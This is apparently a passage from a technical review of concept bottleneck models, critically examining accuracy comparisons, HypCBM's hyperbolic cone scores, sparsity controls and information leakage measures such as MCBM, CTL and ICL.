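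Without the gate and the accompanying dropout, UCBM's lead over LF-CBM rises to 1.5 points on ImageNet and 1.2 on Places365. Both models then use most or all of their concept banks for every image, so UCBM's discovered concepts seem to give it a modest advantage. With the gate and dropout, UCBM loses part of that advantage but uses far fewer concepts per image.

The models still differ in the number of weights per class (NEC). Both have sparse final layers, but Schrodi and colleagues chose UCBM's penalty to balance accuracy and sparsity and didn't match its NEC to LF-CBM's. LF-CBM gains 2.1 points on ImageNet with a dense final layer, so a moderate difference in NEC could account for some of UCBM's 0.94-point advantage.

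The later version, *Selective Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (Schrodi, Schur and colleagues, 2025), adds VLG-CBM at NEC 5, or five weights per class, as a baseline and reports that UCBM mostly outperforms the baselines. UCBM's new gate keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring concepts. On ImageNet, UCBM uses 42 concepts per photograph, while VLG-CBM uses about 3,019 despite having so few weights per class. Because UCBM limits active concepts but has no fixed NEC, and VLG-CBM limits weights instead, the comparison can't show which would be more accurate under the same limit.

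## Does hyperbolic geometry explain the gain of the hyperbolic concept model?

In May 2026, Uyterlinde, Mishra and Mettes presented HypCBM, a CBM that scores concepts in a curved space. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* reports that HypCBM beats LF-CBM at every budget tested, and attributes the gain to geometry. HypCBM's scores are also much sparser than LF-CBM's, so the paper includes a control for sparsity. The gain is real, but the control doesn't rule out sparsity as a cause, and other evidence suggests that the curvature has almost no effect.

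### How HypCBM scores a concept

Many concepts form trees. "Animal" includes "dog", which includes "corgi", and the number of branches can grow exponentially with depth. Flat space has too little room for such a tree, while hyperbolic space has plenty. In a hyperbolic plane with curvature $-\kappa$, a circle of radius $r$ has circumference

$$\frac{2\pi \sinh(\sqrt{\kappa}\,r)}{\sqrt{\kappa}}$$

With $\kappa = 0.1$, the value HypCBM uses, a circle of radius 20 has a circumference about 44 times as long as it would have on a flat plane. This leaves room to place general concepts near the centre and their many special cases further out.

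HypCBM gets its image and text vectors from a frozen backbone, HyCoCLIP, which Pal, van Spengler and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Compositional Entailment Learning for Hyperbolic Vision-Language Models*. HyCoCLIP resembles CLIP, except that a final step called the exponential map moves each vector from flat space into hyperbolic space. Training pulls images towards their captions. It also gives each general item an entailment cone, a region that opens outwards from the item, and penalises the network when a more specific item falls outside it. For example, "a dog asleep on a sofa" should fall inside the cone of "dog".

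Uyterlinde and colleagues use these cones to score concepts. A concept with vector $v_i$ has a cone with half-aperture (the angle from the cone's axis to its edge)

$$\omega_i = \arcsin\left(\frac{2\gamma}{\sqrt{\kappa}\,\lVert v_i\rVert}\right)$$

where $\gamma$ is a constant, set to 0.04. Shorter vectors, which are meant to represent more general concepts, get wider cones.

The next step is to find the image's position relative to the cone. Draw a line from the centre of the space through the concept and continue it outwards. The exterior angle $\phi_i$ is the angle, measured at the concept, between this line and the direction to the image. The concept score is

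$$c_i = \max\left(0,\; \eta - \frac{\phi_i}{\omega_i}\right)$$

The cut-off $\eta$ is 1.4 or 1.5, depending on the dataset, so an image can lie somewhat outside the original cone and still activate the concept.

In an invented example with lengths typical for this backbone, a concept has length 0.32 and an image has length 0.64. The concept's half-aperture is 52°. If the two vectors are 30° apart, the exterior angle is about 54°, and with $\eta = 1.4$ the score is $1.4 - 54/52 \approx 0.36$. If they are 60° apart, the exterior angle is about 90° and the score is zero. A more general concept of length 0.27 has a half-aperture of 70° and would still score about 0.17 at 60°.

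The scores are sparse because the formula sets every concept beyond the cut-off to exactly zero. Cosine similarity has no such cut-off. (The LF-CBM in this comparison appears to use cosine similarities directly instead of training a concept layer, since the paper lists it as having no learned modules.)

### Accuracy at each budget

The budget $K$ here limits active concepts rather than weights per class, so these accuracies can't be compared with those at equal NEC. The CLIP and HyCoCLIP backbones were both trained on about 20 million image–text pairs.

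| Dataset | Model and backbone | K = 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | No limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-100 | LF-CBM, HyCoCLIP | 25.6% | 34.6% | 56.3% | 61.6% | 62.6% | 69.5% |
| | LF-CBM, CLIP | 39.7% | 48.9% | 55.4% | 60.6% | 64.5% | 67.9% |
| | HypCBM, HyCoCLIP | 44.3% | 54.4% | 60.9% | 69.7% | 71.8% | 72.2% |
| SUN397 (scenes) | LF-CBM, HyCoCLIP | 34.3% | 44.2% | 50.4% | 59.1% | 61.5% | 72.1% |
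| | LF-CBM, CLIP | 45.8% | 53.4% | 61.3% | 67.0% | 68.6% | 70.5% |
| | HypCBM, HyCoCLIP | 49.3% | 58.3% | 65.7% | 69.9% | 71.3% | 72.3% |
| ImageNet | LF-CBM, HyCoCLIP | 10.2% | 15.5% | 26.0% | 40.6% | 46.2% | 57.9% |
| | LF-CBM, CLIP | 7.7% | 15.3% | 30.7% | 47.3% | 53.7% | 55.3% |
| | HypCBM, HyCoCLIP | 17.9% | 34.6% | 44.2% | 52.3% | 56.8% | 58.1% |

HypCBM has the highest accuracy in every column, and most of its leads are unlikely to be due to chance. On CIFAR-100 at $K = 20$, the standard deviation between runs was only 0.09 points for HypCBM and 0.13 for LF-CBM.

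HypCBM's lead depends heavily on the baseline's backbone. On SUN397 at $K = 5$, HypCBM leads LF-CBM by 15.0 points when both use HyCoCLIP, but by only 3.5 when LF-CBM uses CLIP. Cosine similarity seems to work poorly with HyCoCLIP at small budgets, perhaps because it ignores vector length, which HyCoCLIP's training uses.

Without a limit on how many concepts the final layer can use, HypCBM's lead on the same backbone is 2.7 points on CIFAR-100 and only 0.2 on both SUN397 and ImageNet. The two kinds of score therefore give similar accuracy on the larger datasets. CUB is an exception, with 45.3% for HypCBM and 28.1% for LF-CBM, but LF-CBM reaches 41.8% there with CLIP, which reduces the lead to 3.5 points.

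Uyterlinde and colleagues also compare HypCBM with LF-CBM on a large CLIP trained on 400 million pairs. On SUN397 at $K = 20$, HypCBM scores 65.7% and LF-CBM scores 58.8%, which they interpret as geometry making up for less training data. But LF-CBM on the small CLIP scores 61.3%, so it also beats LF-CBM on the large CLIP, without hyperbolic geometry. The large CLIP's advantage appears when $K$ is not limited, and LF-CBM on it then reaches 79.0%.

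### The control for sparsity

To test whether sparse scores explain the gain, Uyterlinde and colleagues kept only LF-CBM's $K$ highest concept scores and set the rest to zero. They ran this control on two datasets, using the CLIP backbone.

| Dataset | Model | K = 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-100 | LF-CBM | 39.7% | 48.9% | 55.4% | 60.6% | 64.5% |
| | LF-CBM, top K only | 25.0% | 39.1% | 55.1% | 61.3% | 63.1% |
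| | HypCBM | 44.3% | 54.4% | 60.9% | 69.7% | 71.8% |
| SUN397 | LF-CBM | 45.8% | 53.4% | 61.3% | 67.0% | 68.6% |
| | LF-CBM, top K only | 42.3% | 50.2% | 58.4% | 67.2% | 68.7% |
| | HypCBM | 49.3% | 58.3% | 65.7% | 69.9% | 71.3% |

They conclude that sparsity isn't the cause, because if it were, making LF-CBM sparse would help rather than hurt. They also write that the cut consistently hurts, but in three of the ten cells it slightly helps, by 0.7 points on CIFAR-100 at $K = 50$ and by 0.2 and 0.1 on SUN397 at $K = 50$ and 100. It does hurt at small budgets, most of all on CIFAR-100 at $K = 5$, where accuracy falls by 14.7 points.

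The larger problem is that the inference rests on only one way of making scores sparse. That method lowers accuracy at small budgets, but another might raise it. Keeping the five highest cosine scores is crude, because some phrases may score fairly high for almost every image and would fill the five places without helping to tell the classes apart. HypCBM instead gives each concept its own cut-off and keeps every concept that passes.

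The learned gate in Schrodi and colleagues' UCBM switched off nearly all concepts on ImageNet with little loss in performance, so an LF-CBM with well-chosen cut-offs could plausibly do much better than the top-K version. The paper also doesn't report retraining the final layer after the cut, which may have weakened the baseline further.

HypCBM also had more tuning. For SUN397 and CUB, Uyterlinde and colleagues chose $\eta$ by validation accuracy after an automatic method based on WordNet, a database of word meanings arranged in a hierarchy, gave poor results. They set $\gamma$ to suit the lengths of the concept vectors and removed concepts with vectors shorter than 0.27 from the bank. Both models used the filtered bank, but the filter helped HypCBM more. The top-K baseline had no comparable setting.

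Finally, the top-K baseline uses CLIP as its backbone, while HypCBM uses HyCoCLIP. The paper includes one LF-CBM with HypCBM's backbone and another with its sparsity, but gives no accuracy result for an LF-CBM with both. The control therefore can't separate the effect of the cone scores from that of the backbone, even if top-K cutting were a fair way to match sparsity.

### Changing the backbone

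An ablation in the paper's appendix applies the cone scores to other backbones. Together with the main results, it covers all four combinations of score and backbone on SUN397.

| Budget | Concept score | CLIP | HyCoCLIP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| K = 50 | Cosine | 67.0% | 59.1% |
| | Cone | 51.7% | 69.9% |
| No limit | Cosine | 70.5% | 72.1% |
| | Cone | 67.3% | 72.3% |

At $K = 50$, moving from cosine scores on CLIP to cone scores on HyCoCLIP raises accuracy by 2.9 points. The two changes help only in combination, since changing the backbone alone lowers accuracy by 7.9 points and changing the score alone lowers it by 15.3. As in the invented example of splitting a gain, the credit each change gets depends on their order. Switching to the cone score adds 10.8 points if it comes second and subtracts 15.3 if it comes first.

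CLIP is a poor test of the cone score, though. Its vectors all have the same length, so every concept gets the same cone width. Uyterlinde and colleagues also had to roughly double $\eta$ for CLIP, which activated most of the concepts and removed much of the sparsity.

MERU (Desai, Nickel and colleagues, 2023, *Hyperbolic Image-Text Representations*) is a better comparison because it is hyperbolic and trained with cones. With cone scores, its accuracy on SUN397 is 51.1% at $K = 50$ and 69.7% without a limit. It does no better than CLIP at $K = 50$, so a hyperbolic backbone alone isn't enough to produce the gain. The explanation in the paper is that HyCoCLIP, unlike MERU, also learns which texts are more general than others. But MERU needed the doubled $\eta$ too, so this comparison doesn't hold sparsity constant either.

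HyCoCLIP also had more training data. Pal and colleagues gave it 35.9 million additional pairs, each made up of a cropped image region and a phrase describing it. Their larger CLIP and MERU models, which are probably the ones in the HypCBM comparison, didn't have these pairs. They also trained a smaller CLIP model with and without the pairs, and tested both versions without any further training on the target classes.

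| Smaller backbone | CIFAR-100 | SUN397 | ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP | 42.6% | 49.5% | 36.7% |
| CLIP with the extra pairs | 54.8% | 46.1% | 36.2% |
| HyCoCLIP | 53.6% | 52.5% | 41.7% |

On CIFAR-100, the extra pairs account for all of HyCoCLIP's advantage over CLIP. On SUN397 and ImageNet, they slightly lower CLIP's accuracy, so HyCoCLIP's advantage there must come from how it was trained. The extra data may therefore explain part of HypCBM's lead over LF-CBM on CLIP for CIFAR-100, but probably not for the other two datasets.

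Uyterlinde and colleagues acknowledge that their ablations only partly separate geometry from the design of the score. They suggest comparing backbones that differ in geometry but have the same training objective.

### How curved is the space?

Two other groups of experiments suggest that HyCoCLIP makes almost no use of its curvature. This is possible because its image vectors have a length of only about 0.64. By the circumference formula, a circle of that radius is just 0.7% longer than a flat one, whereas at a radius of 20 the difference is enormous. *Is the Geometry Doing the Work?* (Kim, Kim and Jang, 2026) measured the vectors in seven released hyperbolic models and found a distortion of at most about 2%.

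*How Hyperbolic Are Hyperbolic Vision-Language Models?* (Byrman, Das and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of hyperbolic geometry directly by removing the exponential map from the released HyCoCLIP model and classifying images using ordinary flat distances. Accuracy changed by no more than 0.2 points on any of the 16 datasets. Mettes co-wrote this paper as well as the HyCoCLIP and HypCBM papers.

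Curvature could still have helped during training, so Byrman and colleagues also trained flat versions of HyCoCLIP, MERU and two similar models from scratch, with the same losses and about three million image–text pairs. The flat version had higher average classification accuracy in six of eight comparisons. These results suggest that the training works without curvature, but they aren't evidence that flat space is better, because the differences were mostly small and each model had only one training run.

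None of these experiments involved a CBM, but the cone score doesn't need curvature either. *Embedding Geometries of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training* (2024) gives a flat version of the entailment cone, with half-aperture

$$\omega_i = \arcsin\left(\frac{R}{\lVert v_i\rVert}\right)$$

Setting $R = 2\gamma/\sqrt{\kappa} \approx 0.253$ gives exactly HypCBM's formula. Only the exterior angle differs, and in the earlier example it is 54.2° in the hyperbolic calculation and 53.8° in the flat one.

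If curvature isn't responsible, the useful part of the cone score may be its separate cut-off for each concept. HyCoCLIP's image vectors all have nearly the same length, so the exterior angle depends almost entirely on the concept's length and the angle between the concept and image vectors. For a given concept, a smaller angle between the vectors always means a smaller exterior angle. The cone score is therefore close to a rescaled cosine similarity that drops to zero below a cut-off set by the concept's length. In the example, with $\eta = 1.4$, the cut-off is a cosine similarity of about 0.71 for the concept of length 0.32 and about 0.30 for the concept of length 0.27.

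HyCoCLIP doesn't appear to have learned these cut-offs. It was trained with $\gamma = 0.1$, which gives any concept vector shorter than about 0.63 a fully open cone, with a half-aperture of 90°. Kim and colleagues and Uyterlinde and colleagues found that the trained model's text vectors have fully open cones. The differences in cone width that HypCBM relies on appear only because Uyterlinde and colleagues lowered $\gamma$ to 0.04 after training.

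Vector length could still indicate how general a concept is, but the evidence is mixed. Kim and colleagues tested whether CIFAR-100's specific classes had longer vectors than their own parent categories more often than they did with randomly assigned parents. They found no such effect in HyCoCLIP, although their test could reliably detect only differences of about 13.5 percentage points or more. They did find that captions of whole images tend to have longer vectors than phrases describing parts of the same images, which is the kind of relation HyCoCLIP was trained on.

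### Consistency and corrections

Uyterlinde and colleagues also tested whether activating a specific concept activates its parent, as "school" should activate "building". They measured consistency as the share of active child concepts whose parent is also active. For this test they used an LF-CBM with the same backbone and, on average, the same number of active concepts, a match that the accuracy results lack.

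| Consistency on SUN397 | η = 1.5 | η = 1.4 | η = 1.3 | η = 1.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HypCBM, HyCoCLIP | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| LF-CBM, HyCoCLIP | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.05 |

The cone score clearly does better, but matching the average number of active concepts doesn't make this a fair test of hierarchy. Suppose a parent is active on 80% of images and its child, independently, on 10%. Consistency is then 0.80, because the parent is active on 80% of images whether or not the child is. If both are active on 45% of images, the average is the same but consistency is 0.45. HypCBM gives concepts with shorter vectors wider cones, so if parents tend to have shorter vectors, they will be active more often and consistency will rise for this reason alone. Pairing each child with a random parent would show how much of the 0.84 is due to this effect.

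At $\eta = 1.4$, the value used for the SUN397 accuracies, 46% of active child concepts have an inactive parent, although the paper describes HypCBM's scores as hierarchically consistent by construction.

Curvature is evidently not necessary for consistent concepts, since a flat model can reach similar consistency. CLIP$^{RE}$, a version of the large CLIP with additional training on hierarchies, scores 0.62 on SUN397 at $\eta = 1.4$, compared with 0.54 for HypCBM. On ImageNet, it scores higher than HypCBM at the two looser cut-offs and lower at the two stricter ones. The comparison is uneven, however, because CLIP$^{RE}$ had a larger training set.

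HypCBM also uses cones when a person corrects a concept. Switching off a parent switches off every concept that counts as its descendant. In one example, the model mistakes a locker room for a server room. Switching off "electrical equipment" also switches off "circuit breaker" and "technical equipment", which corrects the prediction. Technical equipment is arguably the broader category, so it isn't an obvious descendant. In simulated corrections at matched sparsity, HypCBM fixed 19% more wrong predictions than LF-CBM.

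A concept counts as a descendant if its exterior angle from the parent is less than the parent's half-aperture times a multiplier. Uyterlinde and colleagues fitted the multiplier to WordNet pairs and got $8.62\,(\lVert v\rVert - 0.09)$, where $v$ is the parent's vector. They attribute its growth with $\lVert v\rVert$ to the exponential expansion of hyperbolic space. A simpler explanation is that the multiplier cancels the narrowing of the cone.

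| Parent's length | Half-aperture | Multiplier | Largest exterior angle allowed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.27 | 69.6° | 1.55 | 108° |
| 0.32 | 52.2° | 1.98 | 104° |
| 0.40 | 39.2° | 2.67 | 105° |
| 0.50 | 30.4° | 3.53 | 107° |

The limit is nearly the same for every parent, so a fixed limit of about 105° would identify almost the same descendants without using cone widths.

The correction test also gives HypCBM an advantage that has little to do with geometry, because one correction to HypCBM can change several concepts. Uyterlinde and colleagues tried giving LF-CBM the same ability using WordNet, but this made no difference because none of the concepts that contributed most had valid children there. A better control would let LF-CBM switch off the same number of related concepts, chosen by the similarity of their text vectors.

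### The missing experiment

An experiment with the existing HyCoCLIP backbone could answer most of the open questions without any new backbone training. It would use one concept bank and compare five ways of scoring the concepts.

| Concept score | What a comparison with HypCBM would test |
| --- | --- |
| HypCBM's cone score | – |
| The same score, calculated with flat geometry | Whether curvature matters when scoring |
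| The cone score with concept lengths shuffled | Whether each concept's own length matters |
| Cosine similarity with a cut-off for each concept | Whether the cone adds anything beyond sparsity |
| Cosine similarity, top K only | Whether the published control holds on the same backbone |

For the fourth score, each concept's cut-off should make the concept active on the same share of training images as in HypCBM. This matches the sparsity of each concept, whereas the published control matches only the average number of active concepts. The cut-offs depend only on HypCBM's activation rates, so they need no cones, but any useful information in those rates carries over. A second version with cut-offs tuned on validation data would show how well cosine similarity can do without that information.

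The rest should follow the earlier protocol, including retraining and equal tuning. The models should also have the same number of weights per class, so that one with sparse scores can't compensate by using many more.

Testing whether curvature matters during training requires a second backbone, a flat HyCoCLIP trained with the same losses and image regions. Byrman and colleagues have already trained such pairs on the smaller dataset, so a first comparison could use those. A full-size version would take more compute but would be feasible, since Pal and colleagues report 73 hours of training for their larger HyCoCLIP.

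The flat and hyperbolic cone scores will probably give almost identical accuracy because their angles differ so little. It is much harder to predict whether cosine similarity with separate cut-offs would match them. If it did, HypCBM's gain at small budgets would come from choosing which concepts to switch off, and the same method might help any backbone with suitable cut-offs.

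## What if each concept carries more information than its name?

Two models can have the same number of concepts, weights per class and active concepts per image, and still differ in capacity, because one model's concept scores may give the final layer more information. Information leakage occurs when a concept score carries information about the class beyond what the concept's name describes. A score for "yellow belly" should indicate only whether the bird has a yellow belly, and counting concepts doesn't reveal whether the score also carries other information about the bird.

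### One score, four species

Suppose a classifier must separate four equally common species using a single concept, "yellow belly". Let $c$ be the concept's true value (1 for yes, 0 for no) and $\hat c$ the model's score. Suppose also that the model gives every photograph of a species the same score.

| Species | True value $c$ | Score $\hat c$ | Class score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goldfinch | 1 | 0.9 | $4\hat c$ |
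| Yellow warbler | 1 | 0.6 | $3\hat c + 0.8$ |
| House sparrow | 0 | 0.4 | $2\hat c + 1.3$ |
| Crow | 0 | 0.1 | $\hat c + 1.5$ |

For a warbler, the class scores are 2.4 for goldfinch, 2.6 for warbler, 2.5 for sparrow and 2.1 for crow, so the classifier predicts the right species. It also predicts the other three species correctly. The classifier has one concept and one non-zero weight per class, so its NEC is 1.

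If the concept layer passes on only a yes or a no, goldfinches and warblers both get 1, sparrows and crows both get 0, and no final layer can classify more than half of the photographs correctly. Identifying one of four equally likely species takes two bits. The continuous score conveys both, while a yes or no conveys only one. Yet the two classifiers have the same number of concepts and, with a threshold of 0.5, both have perfect concept accuracy.

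The extra bit can also make an accurate correction cause a wrong prediction. A user who sees a score of 0.6 for the warbler and confirms from the photograph that its belly is yellow will set the score to 1. Goldfinch then gets 4.0 and warbler 3.8, so the classifier wrongly predicts goldfinch.

Some of the extra information may be legitimate. Perhaps goldfinches have brighter bellies than warblers, and a sparrow's pale brown is closer to yellow than a crow's black. But the same four numbers could arise if the score partly tracked the bird's size or the background, so we can't tell from the scores alone which explanation is right.

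### Why training allows it

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace the problem to the CBM training objective. The concept loss rewards a score for predicting its concept but doesn't penalize it for carrying other information. In the extreme case, a single score could encode the whole image.

In their terms, training increases $I(\hat C_j; C_j)$, the mutual information between a score and its concept, which is the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. They want training to reduce a second quantity as well:

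$$I(\hat C_j; X \mid C_j)$$

This is the information the score carries about the image $X$ once the true value of the concept is known. If it is zero, photographs of yellow-bellied goldfinches and yellow-bellied warblers get the same distribution of "yellow belly" scores.

Their remedy, the minimal CBM (MCBM), adds a penalty for this. For a yes-or-no concept it sets a target of $\mu_j = 3$ if the concept is present and $\mu_j = -3$ if it is absent, and penalises the squared distance between the score and its target:

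$$\gamma \sum_j (\hat c_j - \mu_j)^2$$

The weight $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. The model also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every score. The scores for goldfinches and warblers both end up near 3, and the noise mostly hides any small difference that remains.

In one experiment, models had to separate animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10. The concepts were eight of the dataset's ten classes, leaving out airplane and bird. If each score carried information about only its own concept, the model should have low confidence on airplanes and birds. The ordinary CBM classified them with high confidence, while MCBM's confidence was much lower.

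To measure the leak, Almudévar and colleagues trained small networks to predict a left-out factor, such as the colour of the floor in a picture, first from the true concepts alone and then from the true concepts and the scores. The table shows how much adding the scores reduced the uncertainty about each factor, as a percentage of that factor's total uncertainty. All the factors are relevant to the task. MPI3D and Shapes3D contain images of simple objects with known properties, and CelebA contains photographs of faces.

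| Dataset | No concept training | CBM | Concept embedding model | MCBM, strongest penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 33.5 | 34.7 | 35.1 | 11.0 |
| MPI3D | 35.0 | 28.1 | 43.2 | 0.0 |
| Shapes3D | 45.5 | 8.1 | 15.8 | 0.0 |
| CelebA | 10.7 | 11.5 | 16.8 | 8.0 |
| CUB | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.9 | 2.4 |

On three of the five datasets, the CBM's scores carry about as much information about the left-out factors as the features of a network trained without concepts. The differences on CUB are too small to mean much. The concept embedding model, which gives each concept a vector instead of a number, leaks more than the CBM on all five datasets. On Shapes3D it retains far less than the network trained without concepts, although Almudévar and colleagues write that it always retains more.

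Concept scores can leak information even when it doesn't help with the task. On Shapes3D, the CBM's scores also removed 20.6% of the uncertainty about orientation, which is irrelevant to the task, while MCBM's scores removed none.

The penalty lowers concept accuracy only slightly, from 96.5% to 95.8% on CUB at the strongest setting. It should also lower class accuracy somewhat whenever the concepts alone don't determine the class, as Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge. So an MCBM that has lower class accuracy than an ordinary CBM at equal NEC may have equally good concepts but less extra information.

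The remedy removes everything that the yes-or-no label omits, including legitimate detail such as the exact shade of a belly. It also needs a label for each concept on each training image, and it pulls the score towards that label even when the label is wrong.

### Two leakage scores

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure leakage by comparing the learned scores with the true concepts. Their concepts-task leakage (CTL) for concept $i$ is

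$$\mathrm{CTL}_i = \frac{\max\big(0,\; I(\hat c_i; y) - I(c_i; y)\big)}{H(y)}$$

where $y$ is the class and $H(y)$ is its entropy, the number of bits needed on average to identify it. In the four-species example, $H(y)$ is 2 bits, the score conveys 2 and the true concept conveys 1, so CTL is (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5.

The second score, interconcept leakage (ICL), asks whether two learned scores are more closely related than the true concepts are:

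$$\mathrm{ICL}_{ij} = \max\big(0,\; R(\hat c_i, \hat c_j) - R(c_i, c_j)\big), \qquad R(a,b) = \frac{I(a;b)}{\sqrt{H(a)\,H(b)}}$$

Here $R$ is mutual information, scaled to run from 0 for two unrelated variables to 1 for two that determine each other. Averaging over concepts gives one CTL per model, and averaging over pairs of concepts gives one ICL. Parisini and colleagues use tumours to explain why ICL matters. Grade describes how aggressive a tumour looks under a microscope, and stage describes how far the cancer has spread. The two are correlated, but doctors define and use them separately, so a "grade" score that also contains information about stage is misleading.

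Their experiments use small synthetic datasets with known concepts. In the most striking comparison, they trained two CBMs on 3dshapes, a set of computer-generated images that they sorted into 12 classes using six concepts. Both models have the same architecture and predict every concept and class correctly. They differ only in the weight on the concept loss, which is 0.1 in the first and 0.01 in the second. When Parisini and colleagues replaced every concept score with its true value, the first model's class accuracy stayed at 100% and the second's fell to about 33%. Both leakage scores were higher for the second model. These two models would look identical under an equal-capacity control based on counts, even if it also matched concept accuracy.

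Across 60 or 70 trained models per dataset, the correlation between CTL and the accuracy lost to such replacements ranged from 0.54 to 0.84. Parisini and colleagues call this significant on all six datasets, though the p-value on one is 0.059. They also compare both scores with an earlier measure, the oracle impurity score, which trains small networks to predict each concept from the scores of the others. In their results, CTL outperforms it on all six datasets but ICL on only three, although they write that both do so consistently.

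CTL can detect leaks that the replacement test misses. The test compares the model's accuracy on true concepts with that of a final layer trained on true concepts. In the four-species example, both get 50%, so the test shows no damage even though accuracy has fallen from 100%.

However, CTL counts any information missing from a yes-or-no annotation as leakage, including real differences between shades of yellow. It also requires true concept labels, which most models that take their concepts from a language model lack.

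Parisini and colleagues then used the leakage scores to look for causes. Leakage rose when the concept loss had little weight and when the concept scores were more expressive than the annotations. Removing about a third of the concepts increased leakage in eight of nine comparisons. Using a linear final layer when the class depended non-linearly on the concepts increased it in seven of nine.

The effect of missing concepts matters for any comparison that shrinks one model's concept bank to match another's. If the class labels help train the concept layer, training can favor encoding more information in each concept when there are fewer of them, which may partly offset the reduction. Models such as LF-CBM avoid this because their concept layers are trained without class labels.

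### Vectors instead of numbers

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues introduced concept embedding models in 2022. For each concept $i$, the model computes two vectors from the image, $v_i^+$ for "present" and $v_i^-$ for "absent", and a probability $p_i$ that the concept is present. The final layer receives the mixture

$$v_i = p_i\, v_i^+ + (1 - p_i)\, v_i^-$$

The concept loss applies only to $p_i$. Both vectors depend on the image, so the final layer can still receive very different vectors for two birds with $p_i = 1$. Setting $p_i$ by hand only chooses between two vectors that already carry other information.

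Parisini and colleagues represented each concept with a vector of 16 numbers. Their smallest task has seven input numbers and three concepts. Counting concepts gives the "bottleneck" a size of three, but it passes on 48 numbers, almost seven times as many as the input contains.

In every setting tested, the vectors for a concept formed clusters that matched both the concept's two values and the classes. Models whose vectors contained more class information had higher accuracy, while concept accuracy showed no such relationship. Increasing the weight on the concept loss, which reduces leakage in an ordinary CBM, made each vector more informative about the other concepts too. The datasets had little or no real dependence between concepts, so nearly all of this information was leakage.

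These measurements show that concept embedding models leak, but not how much they leak compared with a CBM. The bias in mutual information estimates depends on the number of dimensions, so Parisini and colleagues couldn't subtract the information in a true yes-or-no concept from that in a 16-number vector, as CTL requires. A comparison of a few small datasets is also too little evidence for their conclusion that these models are "not interpretable" at any setting, though the architecture gives good reason to expect leakage on other datasets.

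### Labels that already contain the class

A model can also leak information through its training labels. VLG-CBM's labels are class-conditioned, so a concept counts as absent in every class it isn't assigned to. If each of 200 species had its own meaningless concept, a classifier would need only one weight per class. This fits the earlier finding that VLG-CBM with random names matched the unrestricted network at an NCC of about 1.5.

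De Santis and colleagues ran that test. When they had the detector look for every concept in every photograph, accuracy dropped substantially with both random and real names, and it again depended on the budget.

The random names show that class-conditioned labels are enough to produce the accuracy. VLG-CBM's real "yellow belly" concept may still detect more than species, because the detector has to find something in the photograph that fits the phrase.

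Most of the defences described so far fail against this leak. Reducing the scores to yes or no doesn't help, because a species detector still works with yes-or-no scores. MCBM's penalty would pull each score towards the contaminated label. CTL would also stay close to zero. A perfect detector for one of 200 equally common species conveys only 0.045 of the 7.64 bits needed to identify a species, so its CTL can't exceed 0.006. Two hundred of these detectors, one for each species, together identify every species, but their average CTL is still 0.006 because CTL is calculated separately for each concept.

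Labeling every concept on every image works, as does running the whole method with random names and measuring how much accuracy remains.

### Unnamed units beside the concepts

Hybrid models add unnamed units to carry information the named concepts miss. This should reduce the need for the named concepts to encode anything beyond their names, but Parisini and colleagues warn that the model may then rely mostly on the unnamed units. The post-hoc hybrid PCBM-h gained 16 points on CIFAR-100 with no new concepts, which shows how much such units can contribute.

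Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, tested how the number of unnamed units matters in Steerling, a language model that learns by filling in masked words. Just before its output layer, Steerling splits its internal vector $h$ into three parts:

$$h = \hat k + \hat u + \varepsilon$$

The term $\hat k$ comes from 33,732 named concepts, $\hat u$ comes from the unnamed ones, and $\varepsilon$ is the remainder. In a version with 1.5 billion backbone parameters, Madsen and colleagues tried 101,196 unnamed concepts (three times the number of named ones) and 168,660 (five times). The larger set did not measurably improve word prediction, scores on two standard benchmarks, or two measures of interpretability, so they kept the smaller one.

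The design doesn't support the conclusion that 101,196 unnamed concepts capture everything the named ones miss, for two reasons. First, the leftover $\varepsilon$ makes the three parts add up to $h$ exactly, so the output layer receives all of $h$ in both versions. Second, all unnamed concepts write into the same 256 directions to save memory, so the additional 67,464 concepts gave $\hat u$ no new directions. The ablation changes only the size of the unnamed dictionary and holds the total information fixed.

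A separate ablation removed the leftover, $\varepsilon$. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, levelled off at about 31% instead of 36%, and word prediction stayed clearly worse throughout training. So the leftover carries information that the model uses. One could measure how much the named concepts contribute by removing $\varepsilon$ and increasing the number of unnamed concepts from zero.

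### Matching more than the count

Comparisons involving vector-valued or hybrid models need to control for width, the total count of numbers that reach the final layer. For example, a concept embedding model for CUB with 112 concepts and 16 numbers per concept has a width of 1,792. A CBM with a single score for each of the same concepts has a width of only 112. A hybrid with 112 named scores and 1,680 unnamed units has the same width as the embedding model. If the hybrid also matched the embedding model's accuracy, the gain over the CBM would come from the extra width, not from tying the vectors to concepts.

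The embedding model could still help with corrections. Changing one concept in it switches a whole vector, whereas in the hybrid it changes one number out of 1,792 and leaves the unnamed units unchanged. An equal-width comparison should therefore also report accuracy after users, or simulated users, correct some concepts.

However, width is only a rough measure of information. The bird-trained ResNet-18 has 512 features, and either of these models is more than wide enough to pass on all of them.

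Another kind of control keeps the architecture and removes only the training objective that is supposed to create concepts. Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026), in *Gated Concept Adapters*, did this for text classifiers. Their model attaches a small module to each of 12 layers of the language model RoBERTa. Every module outputs 56 concept values, and the classifier receives only these values. The main version adds penalties that encourage a few strong, weakly correlated concepts. The control has the same modules but trains only on the task.

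The table compares them on GoEmotions (28 emotion labels) and AG News (four news topics). The metric is macro-F1 (an average over labels that gives rare ones equal weight) for GoEmotions and accuracy for AG News.

| | GoEmotions, with penalties | GoEmotions, control | AG News, with penalties | AG News, control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Performance | 45.9% | 45.1% | 94.4% | 94.1% |
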